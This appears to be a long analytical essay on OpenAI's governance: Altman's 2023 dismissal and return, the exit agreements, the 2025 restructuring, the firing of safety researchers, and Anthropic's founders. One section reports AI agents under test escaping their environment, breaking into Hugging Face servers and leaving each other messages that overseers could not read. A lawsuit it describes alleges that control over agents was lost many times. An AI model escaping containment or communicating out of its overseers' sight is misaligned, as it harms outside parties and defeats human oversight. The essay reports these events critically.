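On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They told Altman on Friday. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports his testimony that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to elaborate. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he recalled saying. They answered that it was too late to stop.

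The announcement gave the same reason. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but remain president, reporting to Murati. He quit that afternoon, and three senior researchers soon followed.

Over the weekend, Altman talked to directors about coming back. According to Sutskever, the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, including its founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

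By Sunday Murati was working to bring Altman back. The directors refused and told staff that their decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third leader in three days. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged that night. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad."

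Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave "imminently" and join them unless every director resigned. Fortune (2023) quoted the signatories' statement that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" and initially counted more than 500 signatures. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent of employees had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and the total eventually passed 750 out of roughly 770. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

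Employees also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only after Altman's return.

The directors agreed late on Tuesday, November 21, to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new board promised an independent review. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman claimed that the company had not lost any employees or customers.

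### Candor, safety or personal trust

The former directors have said they dismissed Altman mainly because he was not honest with them. In video testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, Toner said there was no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised because the board was used to being poorly informed. McCauley testified that Altman's deceptions had created a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

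Toner and McCauley had reason to defend the dismissal because they had voted for it, but Zilis, who had not, also complained about ChatGPT. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes her saying that the "entire board" had raised extreme concern about the lack of notice. She was testifying in Musk's case, represented by his lawyers, and is the mother of several of his children. But she had sent Altman a friendly message on the day of his dismissal, so she was not simply hostile to him.

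Most of the detailed evidence came from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

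The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, but he never asked that executive about it. He also did not speak to most of the other people the memo named, saying in his deposition that "it didn't occur to me". He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

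Murati has supported parts of it under oath. In a September 2022 document that she apparently shared with Altman, she complained that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos, and asked him to raise concerns with her directly rather than through other people. In her deposition she stood by those criticisms and called them "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. She also said the problems continued after he returned. She had started a competing AI company by the time she testified, but the 2022 document predates both that company and the dismissal.

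There is little evidence that the directors acted because Altman was releasing AI too fast, as many people assumed in 2023. Shear wrote on the day he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But Murati said Altman had misled her about safety, among other subjects. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, Altman told her that the legal department did not think OpenAI's internal safety board needed to review a new model. Asked whether this was true, she answered "No". Sutskever included the episode in his memo but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review.

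The directors could therefore have had no objection to the pace of OpenAI's releases and still have thought they couldn't rely on Altman for information about safety. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", which suggests they were also thinking about future decisions. Sutskever had made a similar objection to Musk in 2017.

Others saw the removal as a personal quarrel. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that weekend that Sutskever had been at odds with Altman, in an email published by Internal Tech Emails. Nadella testified that there may have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News. Some of Sutskever's own complaints fit this description. He accused Altman of pitting Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, against him, and of telling the two of them conflicting things about how the company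 would be run. Research on teams links this kind of conflict, over roles and rank, most strongly with poor performance. But Microsoft's executives were outsiders with an interest in Altman's return, and rivalry with Sutskever cannot explain why three directors who did not work at OpenAI agreed with Sutskever.

Altman denies being dishonest. He testified that he was an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" and felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board. The directors had complained, among other things, that he hadn't disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. He said that he had owned it temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. That may answer any suspicion that he profited, but it doesn't address the complaint that directors hadn't known. The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, so they made no finding about whose account of the dismissal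 was true.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the report itself.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 announcement accurately described the directors' decision and reasons. It attributed the removal to a "loss of trust" between the directors and Altman, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. The directors acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They believed that dismissing him would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilize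 the company. WilmerHale found that they acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor added that they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to his seat, and elected three more directors. But conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and the published findings do not include a conclusion on whether Altman misled the directors. The directors could have lost trust in him because he was dishonest or because they were suspicious of an honest chief executive.

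The process also had limits. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he had to leave would have undone the settlement that appointed them. Zilis testified that she was most worried that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. The summary is fairly reliable where it favors the old board, since the new board had little reason to invent those findings, but it is less reliable where it leaves things out.

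### Why the decision did not hold

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overturned their decision. But they gave way, much as the owners of the Market Basket grocery chain did after employees walked out in 2014.

The staff's threat to leave probably did the most damage. OpenAI's models were valuable, but the people who knew how to improve them were free to go to a competitor. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Microsoft's offer made the threat credible by giving hundreds of people somewhere to go together. Without it, they would have had to scatter among competitors or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. Kevin Scott also publicly promised to match their pay, which partly protected them from losing their OpenAI shares.

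Fewer employees were loyal to Altman than signed the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to safety. Murati and Altman had also discussed by text when to send the board the letter, so it was partly a bargaining tool. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, and many might have stayed under another chief executive, but the directors could not know how many. Market Basket's directors suspended their chief executive before dismissing him in 2025, which gave them time to see how the staff would react, whereas OpenAI's directors announced Altman's removal as final.

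Investors had less direct influence than might be expected from the amount they invested. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected one arrangement D'Angelo proposed for the board, but Microsoft did not get the directors it wanted. Lopatto (2026) reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft suggested 14 names, of whom only Sue Desmond-Hellmann joined, and not until March 2024. Microsoft mattered mainly because it offered OpenAI's employees another place to work. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, so the board would have struggled to continue the research without its support, even if it had kept control of the company.

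The lack of explanation hurt the directors' standing with people they needed to persuade. Nadella testified that dismissing a chief executive is a big step, and that without details OpenAI's board looked to him like "amateur city". In their letter, the staff accused the directors of failing to provide evidence for their allegations. People who know only that a successful leader was "not consistently candid" have little reason to give up their colleagues, and possibly a large sum of money, to support the leader's removal.

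However, a fuller explanation might not have been enough. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she told Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons. She still wanted him back because she distrusted the board's process and thought the company was about to collapse. The directors would also have struggled to publish their evidence. Much of it was secondhand, it came from an executive who would not stand behind it in public, and Altman could have disputed each example. Releasing the screenshots would also have exposed Murati, whom they had just put in charge.

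The weakest part of the removal was the board's plan for a successor. The directors told the public that Murati was "exceptionally qualified" and that they expected a "seamless transition", but they had not made sure she would support the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati told them she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" the decision, and did not understand that her own support would do so. Murati might answer that no executive can legitimize a decision whose process she does not trust, but the directors should still have settled the question before November 17. Research on replacing founders found benefits mainly where a good successor was available, and OpenAI's directors had not secured one. Within two days they were offering the leadership to Anthropic and then to Shear.

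After the board removed Altman and Brockman, four directors remained, so the other three could still outvote Sutskever when he changed his mind. But he was the only founder among them, the chief scientist, and the main author of the case against Altman. When he signed the staff letter, the three independent directors were left defending accusations that their own source no longer seemed to support. At the trial, he explained that he had wanted to prevent the company's destruction, but he did not say he had come to think the accusations false.

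The directors had also misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati's agreement would probably have made the most difference of anything the directors could have changed, because it would have given staff an internal leader to follow and kept her name off the top of the letter. Whether it would have stopped Altman and Brockman from taking a large group to Microsoft is much less clear.

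### The case for the directors

The strongest argument for acting suddenly is that the directors might not have had another opportunity. They needed Sutskever's vote, he had recently supported removing Toner, and they believed Altman was skilled at turning people against each other. If Altman had persuaded any one of the four, the vote would have been three to three and he would have kept his job. A formal inquiry would have given him weeks to do it. Warning Microsoft would have carried the same risk, because it could have passed the news on to him.

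This also explains why they told Altman so little, but not why they told the staff so little after the vote, since by Friday evening secrecy no longer protected their majority. Fear of a lawsuit may have been one reason. Altman mentioned possible "crazy lawsuits" against him in his texts to Murati, so both sides were probably talking to lawyers.

The directors' view of their duty was also more reasonable than it sounded. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this was inconsistent with the mission, Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with it. Sutskever recalled this as the gist of her reply, and thought she had put it even more directly. Many people took the reply as proof of recklessness, but a charity's directors owe loyalty to its purposes, and a board that will never risk the organization's survival has no real power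 over a chief executive whom the staff support. OpenAI's founders had chosen nonprofit control so that somebody could put the mission ahead of the company.

Destroying OpenAI would not have ended its research. Hundreds of its researchers and engineers would have continued the work at Microsoft, a conventional company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The charity would have kept the name, the models and its board, but very few staff. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right that destroying the company was consistent with its mission, but he said this was "definitely" not the case in November 2023. Toner's position is strongest if a weakened OpenAI would have slowed a dangerous race or if most staff were bluffing about leaving, and neither was obvious that weekend.

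The directors won some concessions by holding out until Tuesday. Altman returned without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed, and the founders no longer held half the seats. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* suggested that month that the new board and the promised investigation could still threaten Altman. But the investigation strengthened his position, and within four months he was back on the board. By then, three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left it.

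## Exit terms, restructuring and staff dissent at OpenAI after 2023

When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, its safety staff had just seen the board fail to make his dismissal last, despite its full legal power to remove him. Most of the disputes that followed were between the company and its employees, partly because few of the founders remained.

### Founders who left and founders who stayed

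Counts of departures from OpenAI are usually based on eleven founders: Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and the seven "founding members" named in its launch post. The technology writer Siegler went through the eleven one by one in 2024.

Six of the eleven founders, or 55 percent, had left by the end of 2018. Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell left in 2016 and 2017. Andrej Karpathy went to Tesla in 2017, Musk left the board in February 2018, and Durk Kingma moved to Google that year. At Carta's rates, two or three would have left over those three years. Only Musk's exit followed a known quarrel. OpenAI was still a charity without shares, so these founders gave up no equity by leaving, and large companies were competing hard for AI researchers.

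Two more founders left in 2024. Sutskever left in May and cofounded Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman joined Anthropic in August. Karpathy, who had returned in 2023, left for a second time in February and started an education company. Fortune (2024) described Sutskever and Schulman as leaving to focus on safe AI, and reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Schulman said publicly that a lack of support for safety research was not the reason he left, but Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

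The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted two remaining founders in 2026. Altman is still chief executive, and Brockman was still president when Thompson (2026) spoke to him in September for *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The count leaves out Wojciech Zaremba, who now leads a grant program at OpenAI's charity, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring. Including the charity, three of the eleven founders remain.

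### The exit agreements

A few days after Sutskever and Leike left, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

Under ordinary vesting, the founder in the earlier example, who left after 18 months with 1,800 of her 4,800 shares vested, keeps those shares and gives up the 3,000 she hasn't earned. Under terms like OpenAI's, she could lose the 1,800 as well unless she met a condition unrelated to how long she had worked.

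OpenAI's employees held units that entitled them to part of its profits. Under documents that Vox published, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. The documents also let OpenAI decide who could take part in the occasional sales where employees turned units into cash. Control over these sales may have mattered more in practice, because units in a private company cannot be sold on an open market. A former employee excluded from every sale might wait years to get any money from valuable units.

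Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman responded to the reports by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it, and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published documents from April 2023, with his signature, that gave the company this power. The signature doesn't prove that he knew about it, since chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. But the old board had also questioned whether people could rely on what Altman told them.

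On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. Senior employees who left are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, so the release may have missed some of the people who knew most. In June the company said former employees could sell their units on the same terms as current ones.

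The clause could have kept people quiet even if, as Altman said, OpenAI never used it, so his defense is weaker than it sounds. We can't tell how many people stayed quiet because of it. Vesting normally gives a company a hold over people until they have earned their shares. OpenAI extended that hold past the end of the job and applied it to speech. This mostly protects the company's reputation in an ordinary company, but when a charity controls the company, it also keeps information from the public and the attorneys general, who need it to judge whether the charity is following its purpose.

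The agreements also make earlier departures harder to interpret. In his farewell message, three days before the Vox story, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He may well have meant it, but a friendly farewell is weak evidence of the writer's views when an unfriendly one could cost them a fortune. The same applies to anyone who left with equity before May 2024. Founders can easily avoid this problem by stating in the original share plan that vested shares stay with their owner whatever the owner says later.

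### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that its charity would no longer control. In May 2025 it decided that the charity would keep control, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The revised restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, when the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC.

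According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI previously capped investors' profits, and the foundation was entitled to any profits above the cap. Now every shareholder's stake grows in proportion to the company's value, without a cap.

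Besides its economic stake, the foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint every director of the company whatever the size of that stake. Fortune (2026) therefore confused ownership with votes when it wrote that the foundation had "ceded 74% control". The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. That wording leaves room for other shareholders to vote a director out too, although the foundation would still choose the replacement.

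The foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company or its material assets, and most new shares that would carry votes for directors. It must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, which gives the state time to go to court but not a veto. The company's directors must publish an annual report on progress toward the mission, and most of them must be independent, though the company's board decides who counts as independent.

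The most unusual condition, in OpenAI's charter, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, without the usual balancing against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has also agreed to let a San Francisco court settle disputes with the attorney general under the memorandum, so enforcement doesn't depend on large shareholders.

The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole organization develops and releases its models. It can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and a contract is supposed to give it the right to approve the company's safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly identical terms, which Transformer's *What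 you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quoted.

### Did the foundation keep control?

OpenAI argues that it did, and on paper it is right. The foundation still chooses the directors, and two states hold written commitments that did not exist in 2023. There is also some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that in the fall of 2026 OpenAI shelved a version of its Astra model that had failed its safety tests. That decision may have been management's, however, and OpenAI had released a later version by November.

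The main argument that the foundation's control has weakened is that its board overlaps heavily with the company's. Nine of the foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board, so at least four of the six votes needed to overrule or replace the company's directors would have to come from those same directors. They attend annual training on their separate duties, which may help a little.

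In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help oversee the company, and the foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive. The members of the safety committee work part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely, but he described a smaller role for the foundation than the oversight role in the memorandum.

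Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site very critical of the arrangement, points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras.

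Critics have also pointed out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in a tax filing. I would give this less weight because the legal mission is the one in the charity's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain reported no change to that mission, though a change would have helped its case against OpenAI.

The foundation's stake had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, which could pay for a great deal of charitable work. It also gives directors who care sincerely about the charity a reason to want the company to grow quickly. The charter forbids the company's directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests, including the foundation's, in safety decisions, but the foundation's board can still be influenced by those interests. Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general has published the contract that defines which decisions count as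 safety decisions.

OpenAI made one change in 2026 that clearly strengthened oversight. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He joined the safety committee but is only an observer on the company's board. His appointment gave the foundation its required second director who serves it alone, about six weeks before the deadline.

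Altman is now the only founder among the eleven directors, whereas founders held three of six seats in November 2023, so a vote to dismiss him would in theory be easier to assemble. But the last dismissal failed because employees threatened to leave with him, and the conditions do not address that threat. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that the company had submitted a confidential filing for a stock market listing. A listing would let employees sell their shares more freely, which might make them less dependent on one leader or simply quicker to leave. It would also bring in shareholders who have never agreed to put the mission first, so it matters a lot whether the Class N shares survive the listing unchanged.

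### A test of the safety conditions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part in the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, but nobody understood what it meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".

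It is not public whether the safety committee knew about these warnings. If it did, it apparently didn't use its power to step in. Otherwise that power was of little use, because the committee can only stop what someone tells it about. By mid-August OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

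In November 2026, California sued both OpenAI and the foundation meant to safeguard the public against it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and obstructed the state's investigation. No court has tested these claims. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, rather than bringing a charity case.

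### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine it. The three published an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day.

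OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose any specific act (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

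The researchers gave three different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said OpenAI objected, in person and not in writing, to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that Astra's design made its reasoning harder to monitor.

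These accounts conflict only in part. Korbak denies doing anything wrong, but not that OpenAI disliked how he dealt with METR, and Wang does not deny having had the access. The remaining dispute is over whether they broke rules that existed at the time, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed people in other departments for the same conduct. Email logs and a written statement of what Korbak was allowed to share would help considerably to settle the first question. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal, but without them outsiders have only the researchers' version of the specifics.

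In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he was dismissed largely because of a memo he had sent to directors about weak security. OpenAI denied this. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

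This is a worrying pattern, but I don't think it proves retaliation. Safety researchers handle some of the company's most sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they would have more chances to break confidentiality rules even at a company that treated them fairly. People who lose their jobs also have reason to prefer the explanation that they were fired for their principles. Whichever side is right, the cautious response for employees who can't tell what the three did wrong is to share less.

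### How employees can object

OpenAI's staff normally raise concerns with their managers, and from there a concern can reach the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether safeguards are good enough. This route depends on staff recognizing that they have something to report. In the Hugging Face case, the staff who saw the early signs misjudged them, and don't seem to have raised objections that were overruled. Better protection for dissent would not have corrected that misjudgment.

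Employees can also go to the board, whose new directors set up an anonymous hotline after the 2023 crisis. Aschenbrenner's case suggests that writing to directors under one's own name is riskier, if his account is accurate. A safety committee without staff would also struggle to check what employees tell it. The directors who dismissed Altman probably had the same difficulty. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to that committee and two other oversight groups, but only after they had lost their jobs. The reported replies came from the company.

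SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected some safety staff from retaliation since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with authority over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so it would probably not cover a dispute like Korbak's.

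Some employees object in public. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as Constantin reported. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Robinson's essay could have put his vested equity at risk under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024.

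Outside evaluators have produced some of the most useful public information. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack in August, in far more detail than an anonymous hotline is likely to yield. But METR sees only what OpenAI agrees to show it, and it needs employees willing to explain what they know. Not For Private Gain noticed that OpenAI's older safety policy commits it to working with third parties on evaluations, while under the newer one, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, OpenAI only "may" seek their input. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

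An evaluator's contact inside the company has to decide every day what to pass on, and may share too much or too little. Before an investigation starts, the company could write down what the evaluator may see and who settles doubtful cases, preferably someone on the safety committee rather than the managers whose work is under review. Korbak would then have known the limits, and OpenAI could have said which one he crossed.

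## Anthropic's seven founders, its trust and its founders' share

A group of OpenAI employees left together around the end of 2020, long before the disputes over exit agreements and dismissals, and started Anthropic in January 2021. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for customers, researchers and money. None of the group had been among OpenAI's eleven founders, so the usual counts of founder departures leave out this split, although it probably mattered more to OpenAI than most of the departures they include.

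### Why the group left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. His sister Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy. Five colleagues founded Anthropic with them: Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3; Jack Clark, the policy director; Christopher Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks; and the physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had measured how models improve with size. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that the group was planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Anthropic's focus later shifted toward products, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to its website for investors.

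Press reports at the time attributed the split to disagreement over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Dario Amodei has rejected part of this account. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he said that he and his colleagues had believed especially strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them bigger would not by itself make them safe. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that neither the Microsoft deal nor an objection to selling products was why he left. He said that what mattered was whether a company's leaders were trustworthy and sincere about safety, and that he had decided pursuing his own vision was more productive than arguing with someone else's.

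Ilya Sutskever gave a less flattering account in his 2025 deposition. As he understood it, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and Sam Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever had raised this in his memo against Altman, which relied largely on secondhand information. Amodei also has a reason to favor one account, because he runs a competitor.

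The accounts fit together fairly well. Someone who does not trust a company's leaders with a dangerous technology will want different leaders, which the current leaders can see as a bid for power. So the split was probably a conflict over rank as well as safety.

### No departures in almost six years

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after Anthropic (2026) set the offer price at $83. All seven founders were still at the company. If founders left independently at Carta's rates, a team of seven would have a 2 to 8 percent chance of losing no one in that time.

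The count of seven leaves out Ben Mann, who left OpenAI with the group and has been at Anthropic since it began. The company has often called him a cofounder, most recently in October 2026. A footnote in its prospectus, quoted in Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" and excludes him from the group that will control the founders' votes. Mann still helps lead Anthropic's experimental products team, so no founder has left the company, whether one counts seven or eight.

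Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price, that is about $19.9 billion each. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent. His stake now seems closer to 1.4 percent, since Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the offer price.

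Having worked together before may have helped Anthropic's founders stay together. Teams of former coworkers were the most stable in Wasserman's research, and these founders had built some of the best-known AI models together. But the same research linked family ties and friendships to faster departures. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings, and Dario had been friends with Jared Kaplan since graduate school.

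The founders also agreed on a great deal before they started. Colleagues who disagreed with Amodei about safety, or did not want to work for him, had little reason to leave OpenAI with him. In a video Anthropic released in December 2024, the founders recalled that none of them had really wanted to start a company but that they had felt a duty to. The video is publicity, but people who give up good jobs together for the same reason have probably settled some of the arguments that divide other teams.

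Amodei has said in interviews that people warned him seven founders with equal stakes would end up fighting. Teams that divide shares equally tend to do worse with investors, but Anthropic did not. The founders had equal shares but not equal authority. Amodei was chief executive from the start, and only he and his sister sat on the board, so the founders had less authority to fight over than the four who negotiated over OpenAI in 2017.

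The company's rising value gave the founders less reason to stay than it might seem. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but founders on an ordinary four-year vesting schedule would have owned all their shares by early 2025, and could have left and still gained from the later growth. Success probably also helped by giving the founders fewer failures to blame on each other and making other jobs look less interesting. With only one company to study, we can't tell which of these kept the team together, or how much was luck.

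### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

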